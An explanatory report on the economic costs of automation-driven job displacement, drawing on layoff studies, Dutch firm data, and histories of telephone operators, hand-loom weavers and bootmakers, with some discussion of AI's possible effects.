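# The costs of sudden job loss from automation: savings, retraining, housing and local economies

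## What does a sudden job loss cost, and who bears it?

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work people used to do. Over the long run it has brought workers and consumers large benefits, but the people whose work it replaces bear costs first. They lose wages for a time, often then take a worse-paid job, and may have to retrain or move house. Economists call these transition costs. Shopkeepers, landlords, lenders and taxpayers with no connection to the employer can also bear part of them. In a 2026 review of research on artificial intelligence (AI) and jobs, Brookings, a research institute in Washington, treats the transition separately from the long-run outcome. The years of transition can be hard even if nearly everyone who wants work eventually has it.

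### Displacement and other ways of leaving a job

Displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the employer no longer needs that person's work. It excludes quitting and dismissal for conduct or performance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) covers people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was not enough work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. By that definition, 7.4 million people were displaced between 2023 and 2025, of whom 3.3 million had been with their employer for at least three years.

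Ordinary turnover is far larger than displacement. In 2025 US employers made 63.0 million hires and recorded 62.8 million separations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026). The separations included 38.0 million quits, 21.2 million layoffs and discharges, and 3.5 million other separations, such as retirements, deaths and transfers. The layoffs figure is too broad to measure displacement, though news reports often use it that way. It includes firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs, and temporary layoffs of more than seven days, according to the bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey Data Definitions*.

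Neither survey separates automation from other causes of job loss. Among the longer-serving displaced workers, 44% lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift, a group that would count both a clerk replaced by software and a clerk made surplus by a merger. Employers' own explanations are a poor substitute because, as Brookings points out, it is more flattering for a chief executive to blame AI for layoffs than to admit having hired too many people after the pandemic.

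### How automation removes tasks, and sometimes jobs

Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, each of which an employer can give to a person or a machine. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, summarise three effects of improvements in machines. Machines take over some tasks. Production becomes cheaper, so firms may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines. Whether employment rises or falls depends on the balance between these effects. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, tied that balance in part to how strongly customers respond to lower prices.

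Bank tellers are the standard example. Cash machines took over two of their most common tasks, paying out cash and accepting deposits. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, found that the average US urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004, a fall of 35%. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, increasing the number of urban branches by 43%. If each branch needs a share *s* fewer workers, the number of branches must grow by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep employment level, which is 54% for a 35% reduction. The actual growth of 43% was close to that, and teller jobs nationwide did not decline as the machines spread.

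The output growth needed to preserve jobs rises steeply as automation saves more labour. Power looms in the 19th century removed 98% of the labour in a yard of cloth, so output had to rise about fiftyfold to keep the same number of weavers busy. Bessen reports that factory weaving jobs still grew, because so many more people bought cloth when it became cheap. Few products today have that much unmet demand at a lower price, and bank branches turned out not to have it.

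Customers began banking on their phones around 2010. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, a commentary by an economist at the investment firm Vanguard, writes that mobile banking removed the need to visit a branch, whereas the cash machine automated a task inside it. The share of customers who called branches their main way of banking fell from 36% in 2007 to 9% in 2025. Branches are now closing, and those that stay open have fewer tellers because of video kiosks and better cash machines. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, an occupational profile from August 2026, reports 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 44,700 fewer by 2035.

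New jobs appeared both times, for loan officers and fraud specialists in branches and for cybersecurity analysts and payment engineers in mobile banking. These may do little to help a teller who loses her job, because a teller typically needs a high school diploma and short on-the-job training, while a loan officer typically needs a bachelor's degree. Total bank employment could hold steady while most of the tellers ended up worse off.

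The same reasoning applies to AI. *AI and jobs (2025)*, a review of the research, describes AI systems handling customer inquiries that human agents used to answer. Researchers use the term "AI exposure" for how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform, but this measure alone is not enough to determine how many people will lose their jobs.

### Three ways to cut 100 posts

Suppose a bank employs 500 tellers and new software means it needs only 400. It can dismiss 100 people this month, give 100 people six months' or a year's notice, or rely on attrition, which means not replacing people who leave or retire. The bank ends up with 400 tellers in every case, but different people bear the financial cost.

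Immediate layoffs fall on incumbents, the people already in the occupation when the technology arrives. They lose their pay at once and start looking for work on the same day as 99 colleagues with the same skills. With advance notice, incumbents still bear the loss, but they can search, train and cut their spending while they are still being paid. That should help, but the American survey shows little sign of it. About 45% of longer-serving displaced workers in 2023–25 had written notice, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics found no statistically significant difference in re-employment between them and the rest. This is weak evidence against notice, because the comparison covers only whether people had a job in January 2026, not how long they went without pay or what they earn now. It also treats two weeks' notice the same as a year's.

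Attrition shifts the loss to people who would have joined the occupation later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that teller employment has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, while job postings have fallen by almost two-thirds. A school-leaver who never becomes a teller is not counted in displacement statistics. Her loss is probably smaller than that of a teller with 20 years' experience, because she has not yet built up skills and seniority in the occupation and can still choose another. But it may not be trivial. Manning and Aguirre cite research finding that people who first looked for work during a recession earned less for years afterwards. Existing tellers are affected too, because they have fewer vacancies to choose from if they want to change banks.

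Attrition can shrink a workforce only as fast as people leave. The Bureau expects about 26,800 teller openings a year over the coming decade, all to replace people who change occupation or stop working, while the number of jobs falls by about 4,500 a year. Those figures imply that roughly 31,000 tellers, or one in ten, leave the occupation each year. Banks could therefore make the whole projected cut by leaving one in seven vacated posts unfilled. At the same rate of leaving, the bank with 500 tellers would reach 400 in a little over two years if it stopped hiring. If the software left it needing only 250, reaching that number would take more than six years.

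Displacement is sudden when many workers in one occupation or place lose their jobs within months or a few years, faster than retirements and ordinary job changes could absorb the losses.

### What the cost consists of

A displaced worker loses pay while out of work and often earns less in the next job. Bahn and Sanchez Cumming (2021), in *The consequences of job displacement for U.S. workers*, add that later jobs tend to have lower status, less authority and fewer employer-provided benefits, so comparing wages alone misses part of the loss. Training, searching for work and moving add further costs. Manning and Aguirre also review evidence of higher mortality after displacement, and of lasting symptoms of depression among older workers with little wealth.

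All of this is private cost, the loss to the person concerned. Social cost is the loss to everyone taken together, so it excludes transfers, in which one person gains what another loses. When a laid-off teller receives $400 a week in unemployment benefit, the money comes from taxpayers or the insurance fund, so the only social cost of the payment is the expense of running the scheme.

| Cost | Who bears it first | How much of it is a real loss |
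|---|---|---|
| Pay lost while out of work | The worker, and the public budget for the part that benefits replace | Whatever the worker could have produced elsewhere in that time |
| Lower pay afterwards | The worker, and the public budget through lower taxes | The part that comes from skills going unused; a former pay premium that owners or customers now keep is a transfer |
| Training, job search and moving | The worker, an employer or a public programme | All of it, including the worker's time |
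| Worse health | The worker and the family | All of it |
| Lower local spending | Shops, their staff and other neighbours | The part that leaves people and premises idle; spending that moves elsewhere is a transfer |
| Missed rent and loan payments | Landlords and lenders | Legal costs, forced sales and homes standing empty; the missed payment itself is a transfer |
| Benefit payments | Taxpayers | Administration, and any harm done by higher taxes |

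These costs cannot simply be added together, because some are the same loss passed from one party to another. If a household loses $1,000 of pay and therefore misses $1,000 of rent, counting both the household's loss and the landlord's would double the total. The output of the old job is not a loss either, since the machine still produces it. Society loses the other work the teller could have been doing. That loss has to be weighed against the savings from automation, which go to the firm's owners and customers. They could in principle compensate her and still come out ahead, but nothing in an ordinary market makes them do so.

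In January 2026, 73% of longer-serving displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work again, against 57% of those aged 55 to 64. Manning and Aguirre's review also finds heavier losses among people who have few savings, have skills that transfer poorly to other jobs, or live in sparsely populated areas. Bahn and Sanchez Cumming report that Black workers in the United States have nearly always been more likely to be displaced than white workers, even at the same level of education.

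### How researchers measure the loss

Comparing a worker's pay before and after a layoff gives the wrong answer, because pay would have changed anyway. Take an invented case. A worker earned $50,000 before losing her job and earns $44,000 four years later, which looks like a loss of $6,000. Over the same period similar workers who kept their jobs went from $50,000 to $54,000. The loss is the difference between the two changes:

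(44,000 − 50,000) − (54,000 − 50,000) = −10,000.

That $10,000 gap, which remains years after the layoff, is called an earnings scar. The calculation assumes that the two groups' pay would have moved in parallel without the layoff. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they check whether the groups' pay moved in parallel in the years before it.

Estimates of the cost of job loss depend on which job losses are studied. A manager who dismisses five people out of 100 may pick the five weakest, and their low pay afterwards would then partly reflect what made the manager pick them. A plant closure avoids this problem because everyone loses their job. For this reason most studies use closures or mass layoffs, in which at least 30% of a firm's established staff go at once, and follow workers who had been there for several years. Most of what economists know about the cost of displacement comes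 from these events, and there are reasons to think this evidence overstates the cost of automation in some ways and understates it in others.

It may overstate the cost because automation is usually less abrupt. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2023) measured automation's effect on workers directly in the Netherlands, using firms' spending on outside automation services such as self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service. In the paper's 2020 draft, a firm counted as automating when this spending jumped to at least three times its usual share of costs. The researchers matched workers who had been at such a firm for three or more years with workers of similar pay, in the same sector, whose own firms would automate at least five years later. They did not use firms that never automated for comparison because automating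 firms were already growing faster.

Over five years, workers at the automating firms lost a total of 9% of one year's earnings because they spent more days out of work. The draft found no clear fall in daily wages among those with jobs, and benefits replaced only about 15% of the lost pay. Workers left the firms gradually. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023), another version of the study, concludes that automation displaces far fewer workers than mass layoffs do.

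The 9% figure, though, is an average over all the established staff, and automation pushed out only a minority of them. By the fifth year, 12.5% were leaving annually, against 8.8% in the comparison group. Layoff studies, by contrast, average only over people who lost their jobs. The loss per displaced Dutch worker must therefore have been well above 9%, and the steady average wage could hide a lasting wage loss among those who had to leave.

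Layoff studies may understate the cost of automation because a closure usually leaves the occupation intact. A bookkeeper whose firm goes bankrupt can keep books for another firm, but if software has taken over bookkeeping, she has to change occupation and can no longer use much of her skill. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) tested this with the skill requirements in nearly all US online job advertisements, and they attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. When new jobs in a worker's old occupation require skills she lacks, she moves to an occupation that uses the skills she has but pays less. Ordinary layoff estimates therefore already include some of the effect of technology, but they average over occupations that changed a lot and occupations that hardly changed, so they understate the losses of workers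 in the fast-changing ones.

For AI, the Dutch results are mainly a guide to what happens when firms automate one at a time. The data end in 2016 and come from a country where most established staff had permanent contracts and could draw unemployment benefit for up to 38 months. If many employers automated the same occupation in the same year, a comparison with workers who kept their jobs would understate the harm, because those workers would also face fewer vacancies and weaker pay growth.

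## How much do displaced workers lose?

Established workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs or plant closures later earn 15–25% less, on average, than similar workers who kept theirs, and the gap lasts for years. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) reports that range for earlier research in the United States and Germany. Individual losses vary widely. Some people lose several years' pay, while others end up in better jobs than the ones they lost.

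### The average loss

Much of this research follows a method that Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) applied to Pennsylvania's earnings records from the 1980s. They compared workers who lost their jobs after at least six years with one employer to long-serving workers who stayed in work throughout. The displaced workers' earnings fell about 40% below the comparison group's at the time of the job loss, and were still about 25% below six years later. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) gives these figures in a comparison of the main American estimates. Three-quarters of the Pennsylvania workers came from manufacturing, at a time when the American steel industry was in decline, so their losses may have been unusually large.

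Later studies covered more varied places. Couch and Placzek (2010) looked at Connecticut around the 2001 recession. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) used national records to follow workers for up to 20 years. Lachowska and colleagues studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in 2008–2010, during and just after the Great Recession.

| Study | Place and period | Earnings gap years later | Total loss, in years of earlier pay |
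|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan | Pennsylvania, 1980s | 25% after six years | About 2 over six years |
| Couch and Placzek | Connecticut, 2000–2001 | 15% after six years | About 0.8 over six years |
| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, 2008–2010 | 23% after five years | About 1.1 over five years |
| Davis and von Wachter | United States, 1980–2005 | – | About 2.5 over 20 years, in a typical recession |

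The totals give less weight to later losses. At the usual discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar lost ten years after the layoff counts as 61 cents. Even so, much of the loss falls outside a five-year window. When Lachowska and colleagues extended the Washington losses over 20 years, the total came to about 3.5 years of pre-layoff pay.

Displaced workers lose more when unemployment is high. Davis and von Wachter found that men displaced from established jobs in mass layoffs lost earnings equal to 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%.

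The estimates also depend on the choice of comparison group. In the Washington study, that group included only people who stayed with the same employer for another seven years. Even without the layoffs, some displaced workers would have quit, fallen ill or lost their jobs later, so the comparison probably exaggerates what they could have expected to earn. The requirement that displaced workers earn something in Washington every calendar year has the opposite effect, because it excludes anyone who gave up work altogether. When the researchers restricted the sample to people who had claimed unemployment benefit at some point, so that the comparison group had also been through a temporary layoff, the gap after five years was about 16% instead of 23%.

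### Why pay stays low

Washington employers report workers' hours as well as their pay to the state, so Lachowska and colleagues could separate lost working time from lower hourly pay. Their main sample contained 2,690 displaced workers. In the first full quarter after losing their jobs, they worked 217 fewer hours than they otherwise would have, from a base of 519. The lost hours accounted for about three-quarters of their lost earnings.

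Five years after losing their jobs, displaced workers were working only 14 fewer hours a quarter, and about 70% of the remaining gap in their earnings came from lower hourly pay. Their hourly pay had initially dropped by about 12% and was still down about 11%. Unemployment benefit covers time without work, so it does not make up for lower hourly pay.

Some firms pay all their staff more than the same people would earn elsewhere, and a worker who leaves such a firm loses this premium. Lost premiums explained only 17% of the long-run fall in displaced workers' hourly pay, according to Lachowska and colleagues, who estimated each employer's premium from the pay of other workers who moved between firms. When the researchers ranked employers by premium and divided them into fifths, they found that 70% of displaced workers had moved to an employer in the same fifth or a higher one, yet these workers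 typically still took a pay cut. The 30% who moved to a lower fifth lost about a quarter of their hourly pay, and nearly two-thirds of that loss came from moving to an employer with a lower premium.

Lost matches explained more of the fall, about 57%. A match is valuable when a worker is worth more to one employer than you would expect from her general skills. A bookkeeper who speaks Portuguese may be worth more to a wine importer than to any other firm in town. She may have taken years to find that job, and after a layoff she has to search again. The remaining 26% includes lost seniority and some employers' suspicion of applicants who have been laid off.

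### What the average hides

An average loss of one year's pay could mean that everyone loses a year's pay, or that a few people lose several years' pay and the rest lose almost nothing. To find out which is closer to the truth, *Adjusters and Casualties* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate loss for each of 15,500 workers who lost their jobs when West German firms with at least 50 employees closed between 2000 and 2005.

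To estimate each worker's loss, researchers looked for people of the same sex, education, industry and occupation whose firms had not closed. They kept the 20 with the most similar past earnings, then weighted them so that their average earnings tracked the worker's own before the closure. Suppose one person with a 60% weight goes on to earn €50,000 and another with a 40% weight earns €40,000. The worker would be expected to earn €46,000, so if she actually earns €38,000, her loss that year is €8,000.

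Over five years, displaced workers lost an average of 1.26 years of their earlier pay. A minority with very large losses pulled up this average, and the most common loss was 0.28 years, or a little over three months' pay. About 23% of the workers (3,631) earned more than their modelled comparisons.

Losses varied widely even among workers from the same firm. Thirty of the workers came from a heating and air-conditioning company that closed in 2000. Nearly all of them had completed apprenticeships, and 20 did the same kind of work. Their average loss peaked in the third year at about €18,000, or 38% of earlier pay. Roughly a third took sharp losses immediately, while others soon earned as much as the workers they were compared with, or more.

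Hanushek and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that "most recover quickly". The most common loss differs from the median loss. When they ranked workers by loss and divided them into ten equal groups, the six groups with the largest losses had, on average, still not returned to their earlier earnings path after five years. A better summary is that about a quarter of workers gain, many others lose a modest amount, and a large minority lose a great deal.

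Both ends of the range are also somewhat exaggerated. The records do not cover self-employment or civil service jobs, so someone who left to start a business counts as earning nothing. At the other end, some of the apparent winners would have had a few good years anyway, because pay also rises and falls for reasons unrelated to a closure. The researchers found that earnings varied far more among displaced workers than among similar workers who kept their jobs, so such changes can't explain most of the spread.

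### Who loses most, and who adjusts quickly

In the German study, workers over 45 lost an average of 1.5 years' pay over five years, compared with 1.1 years for those under 30. Education made a bigger difference: workers without an apprenticeship or degree lost 1.9 years' pay, and graduates lost 0.8. Women lost 1.6 years' pay and men 1.1, partly because a sizeable minority of women earned almost nothing for much of the period.

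A five-year total does not account for how long workers have left before retirement. If losing a job permanently cuts earnings by 10%, a 55-year-old who plans to retire at 65 loses one year's pay, while a 35-year-old with the same plan loses three. Older workers may therefore lose more each year but less over the rest of their careers. They also have less time to rebuild their savings.

These group averages predict individual losses poorly. Age, sex, education, citizenship, occupation, municipality and the closing firm together explained only 17% of the variation in losses. A programme that helped only older or less educated workers would miss many of the people with the largest losses and include many who lost little.

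Workers with small and large losses differed much more clearly in what happened to them soon after the closure. Hanushek and colleagues compared the quarter of workers with the smallest losses ("adjusters") with the quarter with the largest ("casualties"). Nearly all the adjusters went straight to a new employer. More than 60% of them changed industry immediately and about 40% changed occupation, and they were quicker to find work in other regions. After that, they mostly stayed put. By the fifth year, over 80% had higher wages than their modelled comparisons.

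Only about 40% of the casualties found a new employer straight away. Over five years they changed firms about as often as the adjusters and changed occupations more often. But their moves came later and did not lead to stable work. In the fifth year a quarter of them had no job and another quarter were not working full-time. When they were working, their wages were about 60% lower than those of comparison workers. They had moved to firms that paid everyone less, and they held badly paid positions within those firms.

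Moving to lower-paying employers accounted for about 40% of displaced workers' average wage loss in Germany, more than twice the share in Washington State. Lachowska and colleagues suggest that formal occupational training may explain the difference, because it makes German workers' skills less tied to one job.

The evidence that displaced workers should take a new job in a new field as fast as they can is suggestive at best. Hanushek and colleagues matched 855 adjusters with 855 casualties from the same firm, occupation, sex and age group, and the difference in speed remained. But they sorted people by their outcomes, so someone who receives a good offer in the first month will look quick and decisive, and someone with a sick parent or bad luck will look slow. Going back to education does not explain the difference, since few people in either group gained a new qualification and adjusters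 were no more likely to do so.

### Health

Job loss also appears to shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, linked Pennsylvania earnings records to death records. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50–100% higher than expected. The excess shrank quickly but was still 10–15% twenty years later. If it lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose one to one and a half years of life expectancy. Few men of that age die in any given year, so even a doubled death rate means few extra deaths at first.

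Some of the excess deaths among displaced workers could occur because employers lay off people who are already unwell. Browning and Heinesen (2012) reduced this problem by studying plant closures in Denmark, and also found more deaths, including from circulatory disease and suicide.

It is less clear whether automation has the same effect. Bessen and colleagues found no increase in disability benefits among workers at Dutch firms that automated, but benefit records would miss most illness and would not show early deaths.

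### Does it matter that technology took the job?

The Dutch study shows the effects of automation more directly than layoffs and closures do, although the occupations of the workers it covers also usually survived. Bessen and colleagues used jumps in firms' spending to date automation between 2000 and 2016. About 29% of firms had at least one jump. Most of those had only one, and for firms with several, the researchers used the largest.

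Workers' income losses grew slowly, from about 1% of annual pay in the year their firm automated to about 3% four years later. The published five-year total of 9% of a year's pay is an average that includes people who stayed, but leaving rates give a rough lower limit on the loss for those whom automation pushed out. The gap in annual leaving rates between automating and comparison firms widened to nearly four percentage points, so automation can't have pushed out many more than one in five established workers over five years. If all other workers lost nothing, the people pushed out lost an average of at least 45% of a year's pay (9% ÷ 20%). If the true share was one in ten, their average loss was 90%, which is not far from the loss in Washington's mass layoffs.

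Time out of work, to which Bessen and colleagues attribute the loss, can explain only part of it. In their 2020 draft, workers at automating firms spent about 13 more days out of work over five years, which is 4% of a year, but lost income equal to 10% of a year's pay. Falls in daily pay could make up the difference without showing up clearly in the data, though they must have been small on average. By contrast, other researchers using the same Dutch records have found lasting wage losses after mass layoffs.

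Losses varied by technology and by worker. Established workers lost no income when their firms invested unusually heavily in computers. People who had been at an automating firm for less than three years also lost nothing on average, perhaps because they had fewer skills tied to the old way of working, or because the firm had hired some of them with the new system in mind. The published version reports larger losses among older workers and those with a mid-level education. Early retirement was 18% more common than in the comparison group, though only about 2% of workers took it.

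Losses look more persistent when technology shrinks an occupation across the whole economy. Goldman Sachs economists identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980. They then traced what happened to people who lost jobs in these occupations, using surveys that had followed more than 20,000 Americans born in the 1950s and 1960s or in the 1980s. *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that these people took about a month longer to find a new job than other displaced workers. Over the following ten years, their real earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and by 5 points less than those of other displaced workers.

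The 5-point difference is the better measure of what technology adds, because both groups had lost a job. The economists trace much of it to workers moving into more routine occupations that made less use of analytical and social skills. This fits with Braxton and Taska's work on changing skill requirements, which also suggests that skills lose value outside the old firm as well as inside it. The Dutch study may have found so little effect on wages because workers could still use their skills at other firms. A warehouse worker whose employer automates can take a similar job at a warehouse that hasn't, but a telephone operator had few other employers to turn to once the exchanges became automatic.

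The Goldman researchers inferred the role of technology from a worker's occupation, so some of those they count as displaced by technology will have lost their jobs for other reasons. The survey also seems to cover milder job losses than the mass-layoff studies do. According to the television station KTVZ, workers displaced by technology took a pay cut of more than 3% in their next job, while those displaced from other occupations took almost none. Both cuts are far smaller than the fall of about 12% in hourly pay among long-serving workers in Washington.

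Some evidence suggests that an industry-wide shock adds less to displaced workers' losses than one might expect. Hanushek and colleagues compared German manufacturing workers who lost jobs in industries where imports were displacing production with those who lost jobs in other industries. Workers in the affected industries lost more on average, but the difference was small compared with the spread of losses within each group. Import competition is an imperfect parallel to automation, since it can close factories without reducing demand for electricians or accountants in other industries.

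Recessions made displacement by technology worse. People who lost their jobs to technology usually spent longer unemployed than other displaced workers, and in a downturn that gap grew by roughly three weeks. The gaps in their risk of becoming unemployed again and of leaving the labour force each grew by five percentage points. This matters because companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

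Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over the decade as others displaced by technology. They changed occupation more readily and often moved into more analytical work that the new technology made more valuable. Even so, people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 bought homes later, built up less wealth and were less likely to be married at any given age.

AI may not follow the same pattern. Early signs suggest that age still matters. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that AI layoffs are hurting workers aged 35 and over the most, with job searches lasting about five weeks longer. But education may protect workers less than it did before. Earlier machines mostly replaced routine work and left analytical jobs for displaced graduates to move into. AI can also do many of those analytical tasks, so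 a graduate who loses one such job may find fewer openings for another.

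## What happened to workers in past waves of automation?

In most of the past waves of automation that historians have measured well, people already in the trade lost more than those who would have joined it later. Layoff studies can't be used to make this comparison because they follow only people who had a job to lose. The change could take minutes, as when a telephone exchange switched to automatic operation, or decades, as in hand-loom weaving, but slower change was not always easier on workers.

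### Telephone operators

In the early 20th century, an American making a local call spoke to an operator, usually a young woman, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born women with jobs were telephone operators. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, then began replacing operators with mechanical switches that callers controlled with a dial. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover, known as a cutover, took minutes.

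*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses company records and thousands of local newspaper articles to date the switches from telephone operators to dial service. It focuses on about 2,850 towns and cities with up to 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once, and compares the 261 that had switched by 1940 with the rest. Similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, another mill town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939.

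After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators fell immediately by 50–80% and did not recover. This removed nearly 2% of the jobs that young, white, American-born women held in the city. Several times as many women lost a possible first job, because up to 40% of operators left each year and the companies were always hiring. As many as 15% of the women in this group born around 1900 may have been operators at some point.

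High turnover among telephone operators did not eliminate the need for layoffs, because an exchange needed enough operators to handle every call until the night of the cutover and far fewer the next morning. Attrition works best when the work shrinks gradually. A company that lost 40% of its staff each year and hired nobody would shrink by almost two-thirds in two years.

### The operators ten years later

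To learn what happened to the operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find the same women in two censuses ten years apart, which is difficult because most women changed their surname when they married. They used FamilySearch, a genealogy website where people attach census records to their ancestors' pages and often know a woman's married name. They found about 35% of the operators on the site and could follow half of those to the next census, which gave them about 27,000 women. They then gave more weight to the kinds of women who were harder to trace.

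They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances in her neighbourhood, so that a local slump affecting all of them would not distort the result. They then measured how much the gap between operators and neighbours differed between cities with and without a cutover.

Ten years later, operators from cities that had automated were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators. Only about a quarter would have stayed that long without automation, so it pushed out roughly one in three of those who would have stayed. Operators who were over 25 at the start were about 7 points less likely to have any job, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Among those still working, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paid occupation by about 10 points.

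These figures probably miss much of the loss. The census did not ask about pay until 1940, so the researchers ranked occupations by what women in them typically earned that year. A woman who took a pay cut without changing occupation would not show up, nor would one who spent two years out of work and then recovered. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a 1933 government survey that traced 78 displaced operators after about a year. The telephone company had taken back 18, and 33 had found work in other industries, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages. The other 27, about a third, were in neither group.

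### Why later cohorts found other work

Young women who reached working age after a cutover were about as likely to have a job as they would have been without it. This estimate has a wide margin of error, and at the usual confidence levels the data do not quite rule out the possibility that nothing replaced the lost jobs.

The evidence on where they worked is clearer. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points after a cutover, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Some other shares had to rise, but restaurants would have gained less than 0.1 points if the would-be operators had spread evenly across existing occupations. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay. Teenagers more often became waitresses, which paid less than operator work.

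Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the new jobs. They found no clear fall in young women's wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Young women also did not appear to push other groups out of secretarial or restaurant work. Cheaper or quicker calls cannot explain the hiring, because telephone companies usually raised their prices after the switch to dialling, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. The explanation that fits best is that other employers found uses for workers the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. For example, a doctor who had wanted someone to take notes could now find a stenographer.

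It helped that office work was expanding across the country. Where demand for workers was weak, as in the cities that suffered most in the first years of the Great Depression, young women's employment fell after a cutover. Manufacturing cities also adjusted less well, perhaps because factories mostly hired men.

### Why a slow national change was sudden locally

An inventor built a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It converted its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the early delay to the fact that billing, prices, equipment and customer service had developed around telephone operators. AT&T had to change much of the company before the machines were worth using.

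After that, the size of each market largely determined when it switched to machines. An exchange with *n* subscribers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, which is 4,950 for 100 subscribers and about 50 million for 10,000. Manual switching therefore became much harder to manage as a city grew, while a few operators could cope in a small town. Machines paid for themselves in large cities first and reached smaller places as the equipment improved and the towns grew.

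National statistics hid the job losses among telephone operators in Lawrence. AT&T's network had almost no dial telephones in 1920, and by 1930 they made up 32% of its telephones. Yet the number of operators in the telephone industry rose from 135,000 to 182,000 over the same decade, because the network was growing so fast. The total fell to 153,000 by 1940, still higher than in 1920. But the number of operators who were young, white, American-born women dropped from about 108,000 to 42,000 between 1930 and 1940. More of the remaining work was long-distance and information calls, for which companies preferred experienced staff.

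Because exchanges automated at different times, displaced operators could also look for work at those that had not yet switched. Operators employed at the time of a cutover were more likely to move away afterward, and some of the women in the 1933 survey had found jobs at exchanges in other cities.

### Hand-loom weavers

Britain's hand-loom weavers faced a much slower change and suffered far more. They worked at home for manufacturers who supplied the yarn and paid them for each piece of cloth. Around 1770 a weaver earned about as much as a building labourer. Spinning machines then made yarn cheap and plentiful, and manufacturers competed for weavers. According to *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016), their number peaked at nearly 250,000 around 1810–20, and in the best years they earned two or three times a labourer's wage.

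Those high wages made even a poor machine worth developing. William Horrocks patented the first commercially successful power loom in 1803. It wove at about half the speed of a good hand weaver, but it could run longer hours, and factory owners staffed it with women on lower pay. Power looms were about three times as fast as Horrocks's by 1836 and nearly six times as fast by 1860.

Cheaper factory cloth reduced what a manufacturer could afford to pay for hand weaving. In 1800–14 a standard piece of cloth sold for about 279 pence. The yarn cost 189, leaving 90 for the weaver's pay and the manufacturer's other costs. Allen calculates that a price drop of only 11%, to 249 pence, would have left the weaver earning no more than a building labourer. Prices kept falling, and weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s, before their numbers did. By mid-century, building labourers earned three to four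 times as much as the remaining weavers.

A count of layoffs would miss most of the weavers' losses, because many kept working as their pay dwindled. The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* quotes an 1826 *Manchester Guardian* report that the rates for weaving calico, a plain cotton cloth, had become so low that even families with work were in distress. Unemployment was also severe in the cotton districts that year, so the power loom did not cause all of the hardship.

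Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) stress that the weavers who stayed in the trade had few other options, and that the new factory jobs were fewer, worse paid and dangerous. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, says weavers were reluctant to give up control over their own hours. It also quotes W. E. Hickson, an official who investigated the trade in 1840. He believed that young men were leaving it or earning better wages, and thought the old deserved the most sympathy, "having lived on in hope of better times". A slow decline gives people time to leave, but it can also encourage them to wait until they are too old to start again.

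Hand spinners, the women who lost their work to the earlier machines, are the strongest evidence that a new generation does not always find other work. *A historical episode of job-destroying technology*, published in Past & Present, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of Britain's population, were spinning by hand in 1770. The growing factory districts had too few jobs to replace the lost work, and widespread unemployment and underemployment lasted into at least the 1830s, some 60 years after the first machines.

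### Bootmakers and routine workers

Slow change sometimes spares existing workers. In *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, Vipond (2024) used census records from 1851 to 1911 to study English bootmaking, which employed nearly a quarter of a million people when it began to mechanise. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and 144,000 new jobs appeared. By linking individuals across censuses, Vipond found that existing bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their place in the trade, but young men stopped joining it.

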